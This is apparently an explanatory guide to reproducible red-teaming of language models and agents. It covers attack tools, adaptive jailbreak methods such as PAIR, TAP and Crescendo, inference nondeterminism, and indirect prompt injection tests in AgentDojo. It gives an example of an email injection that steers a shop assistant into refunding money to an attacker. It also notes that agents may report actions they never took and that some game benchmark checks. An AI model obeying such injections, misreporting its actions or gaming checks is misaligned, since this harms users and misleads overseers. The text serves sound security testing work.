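GPT-4o looks badly defended in garak's results and well defended in Giskard's. The tools also rank the models differently. Command R was the weakest with three of the tools, but with PyRIT it was among the strongest and Mistral Small was the weakest.

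Judging errors explain part of the gap. Brokman and colleagues labelled over a thousand replies by hand and found that judges misclassified up to 37% of them for some attacks. For GPT-4o, they estimated the margin of error at about 17 percentage points for garak and 9 for PyRIT. Even if these errors accounted for as much of the gap as possible, the rates would still be 38% and 18%. The remaining difference must come largely from the prompts.

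Tools that relied on fixed prompts had the higher success rates, although attackers that adapt are supposed to be stronger. The study is weak evidence about fixed versus adaptive attacks in general, because garak's fixed prompts came from published jailbreak research and PyRIT's figures in the table are for single messages. When PyRIT used several turns, its success rate rose from 9% to 45% against GPT-4o but fell from 30% to 19% against Mistral Small, and the multi-turn test had only 20 prompts. The study is good evidence that two attack collections are not interchangeable.

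Both leading tools have changed a lot since the study, which used garak 0.9 and PyRIT 0.2. It listed garak as having no support for other languages, but the current version can translate prompts into the target's language. Garak now also reports hit@k and, with 30 or more samples, a confidence interval. Garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes how its developers have begun to measure detectors against labelled replies, though not yet all detectors. The 2024 percentages are therefore out of date, but the advice to name the tool and version beside any rate still holds.

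### Fixed lists and attackers that adapt

A static suite sends the same inputs every time, so if the success rate changes between two runs, the cause must be the target, the judge or chance. This makes a static suite the right tool for comparing two versions of a product.

A public list of attacks becomes less useful as it ages, because developers can train a model on it or write filters for it. Rogerio Chaves, whose company LangWatch makes an adaptive testing tool, dismisses most rival products as "basically fancy checklists" in Help Net Security's *Scenario*. He has a product to promote, but testing from a checklist can only find problems that somebody has already written down.

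An adaptive attack uses the target's answers to shape later prompts. In Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), an attacker model writes a prompt, reads the reply and rewrites the prompt. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) writes several versions at each step, drops the unpromising ones and develops the others. Crescendo spreads the attack over a conversation that begins harmlessly and escalates.

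All three add randomness of their own. The attacker model draws its tokens at random, just as the target does, and a judge's score may determine which version is kept. One different word in the target's first reply can change the rest of the attack. Some attackers also choose their strategy partly by chance. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes ARMs, an agent that picks among more than ten strategies by epsilon-greedy search, which usually takes the strategy that has worked best so far but, with a small fixed probability, takes one at random.

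The success rate of an adaptive attack therefore depends on the target, the attacker model, the judge and the search budget. A newer attacker model may raise the rate even if the target stays the same. The tester has to rerun the whole search several times to learn how much the rate varies by chance.

LangWatch's tool, Scenario, wipes the target's memory between attempts but keeps the attacker's memory of every failure. The attempts are therefore not independent, and the formula $1-(1-p)^k$ does not apply, because the chance of success may rise from one attempt to the next. To get independent repeats, a tester has to restart the attacker with an empty memory and count each complete campaign as one observation.

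### Saving generated attacks and replaying them

Testers can combine the two approaches by running an attacker model's search once and saving the prompts it writes as a static suite. Another team can then send the same inputs without access to the attacker model and at much lower cost.

Replaying a saved prompt often gives a lower success rate than the search that found it. Suppose an attacker model tries 25 prompts against one goal, and each has a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 93%, so the tool will very probably report the goal as reached. But the saved prompt works only 10% of the time, and there is a 35% chance that ten replays all fail. The tester should publish the search result and the replay rate separately, and exclude the attempt that found the prompt from the replay rate, since it was selected because it succeeded.

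Conversations are harder to replay than single messages. If the tester resends the attacker's recorded messages in order, the target may give a different second answer, and the third message may no longer make sense. The tester can instead supply the whole recorded conversation, including the target's old answers, and ask only for the last reply. This keeps the input identical in every run, but the target might never give those earlier answers in a live conversation, and an ordinary user may be unable to supply such a history.

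Replay also no longer tests whether an attacker could get around the current defences, because an attacker who sees refusals will try something else. After a repair, the shop's developer therefore needs to run the replay to check the reported weakness, and a new search, with the same attacker model and budget as before, to look for a way round the fix.

Varying saved prompts is a middle option between replaying them and searching for new attacks. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends replacing words with synonyms, changing the formatting or encoding the text, to check whether a defence works against more than one wording. Dheekonda and colleagues distinguish changes that a simple rule can make, such as encoding, from changes that need a language model, such as rewriting a request in another voice. A rule gives the same output every time. A model's rewrites are closer to what real attackers send,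 but the tester has to save them to repeat the test.

Mozilla's security team 0DIN runs a bug bounty programme that pays outside researchers for new ways to manipulate AI systems, and it turns some of their discoveries into reusable tests called probes. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* announces the release of its scanner, which Mozilla built on garak. The scanner comes with 179 community probes for 35 families of vulnerability and six probes taken directly from bounty reports.

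The six probes use techniques that worked against products in use, which makes them more clearly relevant than textbook examples. Anyone can rerun them, but developers can also read them, so a good score may only show that a product resists disclosed attacks. Paying customers get nearly 500 more probes for techniques that are not yet public. These provide a fresher test, but outsiders cannot reproduce the results until Mozilla publishes the probes. Because the 0DIN scanner shares garak's code, agreement between the two is not a replication.

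### An agent that plans the whole test

Someone still has to choose among dozens of attacks and hundreds of ways to disguise a prompt. The security company Dreadnode has given that job to an agent. An operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent selects attacks, writes a Python script, runs it and sorts the results.

Dheekonda and colleagues at Dreadnode tested the agent on Llama Scout, which Meta released in April 2025. They gave the agent 68 goals involving harmful content or bias. It used TAP, Crescendo and a related method, Graph of Attacks with Pruning, and sent the requests either unchanged or with one of four changes: two persona framings, translation and encoding. In about three hours, it carried out 674 attacks with 7,727 trials, and the operator wrote no code. The researchers report an 85% success rate.

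That percentage depends on a generous definition of success. The judge scored each attack from 0 to 1, and 573 attacks, or 85%, scored at least 0.3. But the paper's breakdown of outcomes lists only 401 full jailbreaks and 20 partial answers, along with 253 refusals. At least 152 of the 573 successes must therefore be refusals, and 152 is also the number of attacks that scored from 0.3 up to 0.5. If success means full compliance, the rate is 59.5%.

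Crescendo and Graph of Attacks had success rates of 100% and TAP 96%, which are hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 85% because no average of them can be that low. The rates for individual methods may count goals that a method reached at least once, which would make them any-of-*k* rates. Not every method was tried with every form of request on all 68 goals, which would have taken 1,020 attacks, so some of the differences between methods may come from differences between goals. Unmodified requests had an 80% success rate and encoded ones 75%, which suggests that encoding did not help against this model.

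Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged the replies, so any error in its criteria for success could affect both tasks. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* calls the model Kimi 2.5, and anyone reproducing the study would need to know which version was used. According to the article, Dreadnode picked Kimi because models with stricter safety training sometimes refuse to write attacks on sensitive subjects. An automated test can therefore miss a category because the attacking model refused to write attacks for it, so the log should record refusals separately from failed attacks.

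Running thousands of trials in three hours is a gain in speed. The claim that this replaces weeks of work is weaker, because the study didn't compare the agent with a human team, and Dheekonda and colleagues say a full assessment would take days. They also work for a company that sells this kind of testing. The agent's scripts help with reproduction, since another tester can rerun one without the planning agent. A rerun repeats the plan, but the attacker model will write new prompts unless the tester replays the recorded ones.

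### Automated attackers and human testers

The best data comparing manual and automated attacks also come from people connected to Dreadnode. Dheekonda and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mulla and others, including two of the three people who wrote the Llama Scout paper, that analysed 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. If the participants chose their own methods, those who automated may also have been more skilled, which would inflate the difference. In another 2025 study, AIRTBench, models attacked 70 challenges on their own, and the best model solved 61% of them. Newer models may well do better.

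Both results measure how often an attacker reaches a predefined goal in a set challenge, which is the work that automation suits best. They don't show whether an automated search would find a type of weakness that nobody had thought to include. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at "novel exploit chains", at social engineering that depends heavily on context, and on new kinds of system with little history of attacks.

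No general library contains a probe for the shop's discount code, for example, because no outsider knows that the code exists. The OWASP AI Exchange therefore tells testers to adapt attacks to the application, such as a car dealer's chatbot that an attacker might persuade to quote a price. A person has to identify what is worth protecting, and a harness can then repeat the resulting attack as often as necessary. For agents, the guide also asks testers to set a minimum coverage in advance and to report untested categories as findings. Without a list of those categories, a reader can't distinguish a weakness that the tests failed to trigger from one that nobody tested for.

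### What a test costs

Running each of 500 attacks 20 times takes 10,000 attempts. If each attempt requires one call to the target and one to a judge model, the harness makes 20,000 calls. Replacing the judge model with a keyword search would halve that number.

Providers usually charge by the token, with one price for input and a higher one for output. Suppose the target reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500, and the judge reads 1,500 and writes 100. The test then uses 25 million input tokens and 6 million output tokens. If both models cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (assumed prices, which the tester should replace with those on the provider's current list), the bill is

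$$25\times\$3 + 6\times\$15 = \$165$$

The length of the answers affects the cost more than the number of attacks does. If the target writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer and the provider bills them as output, the same test costs $915. Testing agents on long tasks costs far more. Irregular reported costs of $3.81 and $40.18 per run for its two hacking challenges, so 10,000 runs of each would cost about $38,000 and $402,000.

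Adaptive attacks require many more model calls. TAP needed an average of 25.4 trials per goal in the Llama Scout study. Running this search 20 times for each of 500 goals would take 254,000 trials. If each trial calls the attacker, target and judge once, that makes 762,000 calls. At the study's pace of about 2,600 trials an hour, the test would last four days. Searching once per goal and replaying the best prompt 20 times would take about 58,000 calls and less than nine hours. This shorter test gives a good estimate of how reliably the saved prompts work, but it provides only one observation per goal of how well the attacker searches.

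Harnesses save time by sending many requests at once, and garak has a setting for this. Large runs produce timeouts and empty replies, which testers should not count as refusals without saying so. If 500 of 10,000 attempts succeed and 2,000 return nothing usable, the success rate is 5% of all attempts or 6.25% of those with a usable reply. garak excludes replies it can't score from the rate and counts them separately, so a reader can calculate both rates.

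Checking the verdicts by hand may cost more than all the calls. A person who spends 30 seconds on each of 10,000 replies needs 83 hours.

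## Holding the tested system constant

A harness can send the same attack ten thousand times, but the resulting success rate describes a single system only if that system stays the same throughout. The sources of variation range from the random draw of each token, to the arithmetic behind the draw, to the server and its hardware, to the provider, who can replace the whole model overnight. A tester who runs an open model on her own machines can hold nearly all of this constant, with some trade-offs, but one who rents a model through a provider's API, the interface through which programs send it requests, can control very little.

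### Token sampling

Serving software can make the draw repeatable by tying it to a seed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running models, does this. For each token *i* with logit $z_i$, the software computes a random number $g_i$ from the seed and picks the token with the largest value of

$$\frac{z_i}{T} + g_i$$

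If the random numbers follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, this rule picks each token exactly as often as softmax sampling would.

If the shop hosted its own model this way, the tester could make her ten attempts with seeds 1 to 10 and send the developer seeds 3, 7 and 9. The developer would see the leak on the first try, as with a conventional proof of concept. Seeds add almost no overhead, but they fix only the $g_i$. If the logits differ slightly between two runs, the model can still pick a different token.

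### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from the left, it gets 100.4, rounds it to 100, adds 0.4 again and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real formats differ in how many digits they keep, but all of them round, so the order of addition can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, adds eight numbers whose exact sum is zero in many random orders and gets 102 different totals, all of them tiny.

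Every logit is the result of a long chain of such sums. The rounding differences rarely matter unless two tokens are nearly tied. If "Sorry" has a logit of 4.001 and "Sure" has 4.000, greedy decoding opens with a refusal, but a rounding difference of 0.002 can reverse the order.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

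Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, sent 350 requests to Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, repeated them while the server was handling other traffic, and compared the 512-token replies. The two replies to a request commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. But after the first different token, most pairs had almost no further stretch in common. A short refusal is therefore easier to reproduce word for word than a long answer.

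### Requests that share a batch

The order of the additions usually changes because of the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Thinking Machines Lab showed that a common explanation, that a graphics processor (GPU) adds up results from its many cores in whatever order they finish, is mostly wrong. It repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same numbers each time.

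*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism with a sum of four numbers. When the batch contains one request, the GPU splits the sum into two pairs and then combines them, because cores would otherwise sit idle. When the batch contains many requests, each core can add the four numbers of one request one after another. On the three-digit machine, adding 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 in pairs gives 101, while adding them one after another gives 100.

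The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. Even if a tester sends her attacks to a commercial API one by one, the server batches them with other users' requests, so the replies can differ between busy and quiet hours. On her own server she can process one request at a time, which removes this source of variation but leaves most of the hardware's capacity unused.

The alternative is a batch-invariant kernel, a GPU routine that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With such kernels, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical. SGLang and its main open-source rival, vLLM, now offer these kernels as a setting. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* gives an example request, with a temperature of 0.7 and a seed of 42, whose output stays the same regardless of batch size or order. When LMSYS sent prompts to SGLang in varying batches, normal mode produced up to 18 different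 outputs in 50 trials, while deterministic mode produced only one in every test.

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the amount of work. Some sources report extra time and others report lost throughput (tokens per second), so the last column gives both as the time needed for the same job.

| Measured by | Software and models | Published cost | Time, if normal mode takes 1 hour |
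|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | vLLM, Qwen3-8B | 42 seconds against 26 (55 before tuning) | 1.6 hours (2.1 before tuning) |
| LMSYS | SGLang, Qwen3-8B | 24–55% more time | 1.2–1.6 hours |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang, Llama 3.1 8B | 24–36% less throughput | 1.3–1.6 hours |
| Zhao and colleagues | vLLM 0.25.0, three large models | Up to 74% less throughput | Up to 3.8 hours |

The 74% figure is a worst case from researchers who propose a faster system of their own. Gond and colleagues also have a rival system to promote, but their range for SGLang agrees well with the figures from SGLang's developers. For a small model, a tester can expect to need about 50% more computing time.

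She should also avoid sharing a server with a live product, because one request for deterministic output can slow the whole batch. In one test by Gond and colleagues, SGLang produced 931 tokens per second for eleven ordinary requests. When one of the eleven required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use slower kernels and throughput fell to 415 tokens per second.

Both rival systems keep the fast kernels. The one from Gond and colleagues generates tokens the normal way, recomputes them in blocks of fixed size, and returns to the last matching token if the results differ. More than half of the requests involved no such return. CoRun processes each prompt alone and then pads every batch to the same size, such as 256 requests. This suits a large test run, which fills most of each batch, but wastes computation when few requests are active.

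Zhao and colleagues report 15–324% higher throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Their check for identical output used only 32 prompts per model and at most 8 tokens per reply, whereas the Feynman replies first diverged at token 103. They also compared the tokens' probabilities, which should reveal a rounding difference long before it changes a word.

### Experts, hardware and quantisation

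Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can send the token to a different expert, which changes the result by far more than a rounding error. Some serving systems also cap how many tokens each expert processes per batch, so other people's requests can displace a token from its expert.

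Batch-invariant kernels can keep the routing constant too. The Qwen model in the Feynman experiment is a mixture-of-experts model, and it still gave 1,000 identical replies. In September 2025, SGLang's deterministic mode covered only models without experts, but in 2026 Zhao and colleagues ran vLLM's mode on DeepSeek-V3, which is a mixture-of-experts model. The vLLM developers still describe their feature as under active development.

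None of these modes guarantees the same output on different equipment. The guarantee from Zhao and colleagues assumes the same weights, sampling settings, hardware and software, and the same division of the model across GPUs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that changing the number or version of the GPUs can significantly change a model's replies. The paper also finds that the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought. Such a model may write thousands of tokens before it refuses or complies, so two runs have many chances to diverge.

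Testers should record the hardware and software versions and rent the same equipment for a rerun. If another team can't get that equipment, they should try to reproduce the success rate instead of the exact output text.

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, to save memory. If the stored values are 0.25 apart, a weight of 0.40 becomes 0.50. This rounding changes the model, and no deterministic mode can undo it. A quantised copy is therefore a different target system, and the tester should attack the version that the product uses, even if a higher-precision one is available.

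### How often refusals change

A model's reply can change without changing the verdict. Larsen tested four small models at temperature 0, using vLLM with batches of 32 and no deterministic settings, and the label on their replies changed for 5–12% of harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same text for all five seeds on 73% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so on only 18%.

Qwen's text varied on 722 requests, and the label changed on 72 of them. Llama's text varied on 233 requests, and the label changed on about 44. Most of the differences at temperature 0 were therefore harmless changes of wording. The label also changed on nine Qwen requests whose five replies were identical. The judge must have caused those changes, since it ran at a temperature of 1.0.

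The number of categories also affects how often labels change. Averaged over the four models and all temperatures, 24.9% of requests changed label at least once when the judge could choose between refusal, partial answer and compliance. The figure falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and to 11.4% if they count as refusals, so a tester who needs only a yes-or-no verdict can expect fewer changes.

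Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) varied the target's temperature while attacking five open models with four jailbreak methods. Raising it from 0 to 1.0 changed the attack success rate by up to 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction, but did not change the ranking of the attacks. They conclude that testers needn't report the target's temperature. That advice is hard to accept if the rate itself matters, because an 18-point shift is larger than many of the improvements developers announce. Some of that shift may be due to chance, as part of the study used only ten prompts.

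### When the provider changes the model

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that a provider can change the model behind an API without the customer's involvement. It cites an early case where GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Customers had no older version to return to and no public list of changes. A jailbreak rate could change just as much between two tests, and the tester might attribute the change to a repair that did nothing.

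Setting a seed doesn't protect against changes to the model itself. Testing a snapshot, which is one fixed version of the model, helps more because it makes a later rerun meaningful. Providers often offer snapshots under dated names, alongside a general name that they redirect to newer versions over time. If the product calls the model by its general name, though, its customers may already be using a different model from the one in the report.

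Even a snapshot fixes only part of the target system. The provider may change the filters, serving software or hardware around it. The shop may edit its system prompt or update the documents that its assistant searches. An agent's tools and their environment add further variation. Cesarano and Monperrus counted 11,508 software packages behind a reference collection of 48 open-source AI projects, which gives an idea of how much can change while the model's name stays the same.

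Providers also retire snapshots. Outsiders cannot rerun a test on a retired snapshot, so a second team can confirm the results only before the retirement date. Open weights avoid this problem because testers can keep the files. When a test compares two hosted systems, the harness should alternate between them instead of finishing one before starting the other, so that a change during the test is less likely to look like a difference between the products.

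### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

A tester can look for unannounced changes to the system by sending the same harmless prompts repeatedly before and after a test and comparing the distributions of replies. Comparing single replies doesn't work because they can differ even when the system hasn't changed.

Suppose she asks a model to name a colour 100 times in March and 100 times in June.

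| | Blue | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| June | 42 | 33 | 25 |

If the model hasn't changed, the labels "March" and "June" are arbitrary. She can therefore run a permutation test, in which she pools the 200 replies, splits them at random into two groups of 100, measures how much the groups differ, and repeats the split thousands of times. Only about 3% of random splits would give a chi-squared statistic at least as large as the one for March and June, so she has fair evidence that the model changed.

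Longer replies rarely repeat exactly, so the test needs a score for how similar two texts are, such as the share of positions at which they have the same character. Let $\bar{k}(A,B)$ be the average similarity between a reply from batch *A* and a reply from batch *B*, and let $\bar{k}(A,A)$ and $\bar{k}(B,B)$ be the averages between different replies within each batch. Then

$$D = \bar{k}(A,A) + \bar{k}(B,B) - 2\,\bar{k}(A,B)$$

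is close to zero if both batches come from the same model. It grows when replies resemble their own batch more than the other one. Statisticians call this measure the squared maximum mean discrepancy, and random deals again show how large it gets by chance.

If a provider hosts an open model, the tester can run the original weights herself and compare their outputs with the API's, which may reveal that the provider is serving a quantised copy. Whether or not she can make this comparison, she should collect the first batch of API outputs over several days so that it includes the normal variation from server load.

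Frequent checks need a strict significance threshold. If a tester checks daily and raises the alarm at the 5% level, she has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. At the 0.1% level, the chance is 3%. She also can't tell from an alarm what changed, or conclude from a negative result that the defences are the same. For example, a new jailbreak filter might never affect the answers to a question about colours. The set of prompts should therefore include some known attacks, preferably ones that work about half the time, because their success rates can rise or fall substantially.

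### One path or many

Some testers prefer to remove all randomness so that everyone who repeats a run gets the same result. This is the right choice for debugging. If the target and the judge are both deterministic and a developer changes one line of the harness, any change in the result comes from that line. Thinking Machines Lab argues against dismissing small numerical differences just because the system is already random, since a real bug may cause some of them. Larsen found that a single run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of five runs at the same temperature for 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0.

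But that 98.7% covers only how well greedy runs predict other greedy runs. A product that samples its tokens will almost never produce the exact greedy reply. If the most likely token has a 95% chance at each of 200 positions, the product writes that reply about once in 28,000 attempts. Many of the other replies will mean the same thing, but some won't. If the shop's assistant opens with a refusal 70% of the time and with the code 30%, a greedy test will never find the leak, however many times it is run.

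*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that greedy tests systematically underestimate risk, and that the gap widens as models become more capable. The argument is sound for an attacker who can retry, but the evidence doesn't support it for one with a single attempt. In the experiments by Chouldechova and colleagues, more randomness raised the chance that at least one of 49 attempts would succeed, but left the single-attempt success rate mostly flat. Monteuuis and colleagues found that the effect had no consistent direction, and Larsen's models complied least often at temperature 1.0, perhaps because their replies became less coherent. Greedy tests can also overstate risk. If an attack works 51% of the time because the first token is almost evenly split between compliance and refusal, it may work every time under greedy decoding.

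Larsen's data also suggest that many weaknesses in small models aren't rare. He found 454 pairs of a request and a model with at least one compliant reply in 20, and he expected the median pair to produce one within two queries. A greedy run has a good chance of finding a weakness that appears half the time. But 20 replies are too few to reveal weaknesses that appear once in a thousand, so his study doesn't show how many of those a greedy test misses.

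Testers should hold the randomness fixed when they want to know what caused a change, such as when they debug the harness, check that a new software version doesn't change the results, or replay a recorded failure. They should sample at the product's own settings when they want to know how often an attack works, including for release decisions, comparisons between products, and checks on whether a repair has lowered the risk. If the product runs at temperature 0 on a shared server, testers still need several attempts, because batching can change the reply.

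With a self-hosted model, a tester can sample at the product's temperature using a published list of seeds, and another team with the same set-up can then reproduce every reply exactly. But rerunning those seeds adds no evidence about the success rate, because a hundred runs of seed 7 are still one observation. The second team needs new seeds to confirm the rate.

### Attacking a randomised classifier

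Testing classifiers that add random noise as a defence also requires many draws of the noise, both to build the attack and to score it. If an attacker adjusts an image to fool the classifier under only one noise pattern, the image may fail under every other pattern, and the tester could mistake a poorly built attack for a strong defence.

The standard solution is to search for a change that works on average. If *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, $r_1,\dots,r_m$ are *m* noise patterns and *L* measures how wrong the classifier *f* is, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that gives

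$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L\big(f(x+\delta,\,r_j),\,y\big)$$

and draws new patterns at every step of the search. With 100 steps and 50 patterns per step, this takes 5,000 evaluations per image instead of 100.

The tester then has to score the finished image on many patterns that the search didn't use. An image that fools the classifier under 5% of patterns will fail a single check 95% of the time, but an attacker who can submit it 50 times has a 92% chance of fooling the classifier at least once.

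## Testing agents that use tools

An agent generates many replies in a row and acts on them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop behind most agents. The model receives the user's request and outputs a tool call. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model uses the whole conversation so far to choose the next step. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or after a set maximum number of steps.

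Suppose the online shop gives its assistant tools for reading customers' emails, looking up orders and issuing refunds. An attacker can send an email with a hidden instruction to refund a stranger's order to the attacker's account. This is an indirect prompt injection, and if it works, the shop loses money.

### Why agents are hard to test repeatedly

A small early difference can change every later step. An assistant that happens to open a different email first may finish its task without seeing the prompt injection. If an agent makes its usual choice 95% of the time at each of ten steps, it follows its usual path to the end in about 60% of runs, and two runs both follow it about 36% of the time.

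Tools also return data that changes. The shop's order search finds new orders every hour, and "last week's returns" covers different dates on Sunday than on Monday.

One attempt can also change the conditions for the next. Once the shop has refunded an order, the same attack on that order can't succeed again. Ten attempts on one shared database would show at most one success, even if the attack works 30% of the time on a fresh copy. Leftover data can also make the measured success rate too high. If the emails from earlier attempts stay in the inbox, the agent in the tenth attempt reads ten copies of the injection. Clearing the inbox may not be enough, because many agents keep a memory between sessions.

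An agent's manifest needs more than the model version and the prompt. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) recommends that testers also document tool versions, permissions, the initial contents of the memory and the environment, and the full execution traces.

### A procedure for repeatable attempts

1. Build a new environment from the same saved copy for every attempt, including the agent's memory.
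2. Replace real services with mock tools (programs that imitate a service using invented data) or with recorded responses.
3. Fix the clock, the data and any random choices the tools make.
4. Run the user's task without an attack, to check that the agent can do it.
5. Give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to check that it can do that too.
6. Run the attack, and confirm from the trace that the agent read the injected text.
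7. Compare the state of the environment before and after, and save the trace.

Recorded responses work only as long as the agent makes the calls in the recording. If it searches for a different order, the harness has no response to return and should stop the attempt, because a fake error message would change the agent's behaviour. A mock tool can answer any call because it looks up the answer in the invented data. Recordings are therefore suited to debugging and replaying a particular failure, while mock tools are suited to measuring a success rate.

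The system's final state is better evidence of what an agent did than the agent's own report. An agent may report a refund it never made or make one without mentioning it. For the shop, the test would check for any refund to an account that doesn't match the order. Some attacks, such as leaking data through a web request, change nothing in the shop's database, so the harness also has to log every tool call with its arguments.

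State checks can also be wrong. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched old test logs for agents that had exploited loopholes in the scoring. In one hacking benchmark, the agent was supposed to exploit a specific flaw in a server, but in at least 4.8% of the logs it got credit for crashing the server with a denial-of-service attack instead.

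A yes-or-no check also doesn't show how far an attack got. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises four of the five benchmarks it reviews for relying mainly on such checks. Baek and colleagues propose separating three outcomes. In the shop, the assistant might repeat the attacker's instruction in its summary (model compromise), make a call to the refund tool that the payment system rejects (agent compromise), or complete the refund (system impact). Only the last costs the shop money, but a developer would want to know about all three.

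When the attack fails, the tester still has to find out why.

| Agent read the injection | Attacker's goal reached | User's task done | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | The agent resisted on this attempt |
| Yes | No | No | Unclear: it may have resisted, or simply got stuck |
| No | No | Yes or no | No attack took place |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Hijacked, and the user may not notice |
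| Yes | Yes | No | Hijacked, and the user may notice |

In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under its default prompt, but the traces showed that it often put off financial actions when the request lacked details. It was therefore unclear whether the zero rate came from resistance to the attack. The researchers added a system prompt telling the model that it had enough information to act. This gives a fairer test of resistance, though strictly it tests a different target system, because the shop's assistant may not have that prompt.

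### AgentDojo

Much of this procedure comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an open-source test environment from ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It has four simulated workplaces with 74 tools and invented emails, files and bank transactions. Each test pairs a user's task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal, such as sending money elsewhere. The attack text appears where an outsider could plausibly have put it, for example in the body of an email.

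Ordinary code checks whether the user's task was completed and whether the attacker's goal was met, by inspecting the agent's output and the environment before and after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues rejected a model-based judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge. They report the share of user tasks solved without an attack, the share solved under attack without side effects, and the share of pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal in which that goal was met.

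In 2024, the models solved less than 66% of the tasks without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when they attempted it, so the procedure above checks ability separately.

AgentDojo has grown since then. *SecOPD* (2026) gives the counts for version 1.2.1:

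| Suite | User tasks, 2024 | Attacker goals, 2024 | Pairs, 2024 | Pairs, version 1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

Workspace tasks made up 38% of the pairs in 2024 and make up 59% now, so an overall success rate can change between versions even if the agent's behavior on each pair stays the same. Papers that name the same version can also use different sets of pairs. With version 1.2.1, *SecOPD* uses all 949 pairs, *Render Before Reading* uses 130 pairs with seven attack templates each, and *SecPO* (2026) uses 80 pairs for its adaptive attacks.

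Some of AgentDojo's original tests were faulty. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found tasks in which the attack text replaced information the agent needed, such as the amounts on the bill it had to pay, so no agent could complete them, however well it resisted the attack. Another check required a colleague's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sent the right message plus an extra one failed. After they repaired such tests, the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack rose from 61% to 72%. They recommend their corrected version, AgentDojo-Revised.

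The built-in attacks, which have been public for two years, are a bigger limitation. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a model that rewrites the injection using only a count of how often each version succeeded. PIGuard, a filter for injected text, had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but 28% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. Bhagwatkar and colleagues saw the attack success rate against their own defence rise from 0% under AgentDojo's standard attack to 30% once they added deceptive templates and an adaptive attacker.

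Ma and colleagues also found that attacks worked far more often when the user left the action open, for instance by asking the agent to do whatever an email says. Two testers who word the user's task differently can therefore measure different success rates for the same injection.

AgentDojo remains the common starting point. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses it to compare 13 models, and *AgentDyn* (2026) copies its structure for more open-ended tasks in which the agent must revise its plan along the way. Like other static suites, AgentDojo is useful for comparing versions of a product, but a near-zero success rate for its built-in attacks is poor evidence that an agent is secure.

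### The US government's hijacking tests

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests published on 17 January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. The institute's staff spent several days fixing bugs in the AgentDojo framework and extending it, and they released their version as open source. They also added more damaging attack goals, such as running a program from an untrusted address. They then used the framework to attack agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

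They then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random part of the Workspace tasks and tested them on the rest, so the result doesn't depend on tasks the attackers had already seen. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

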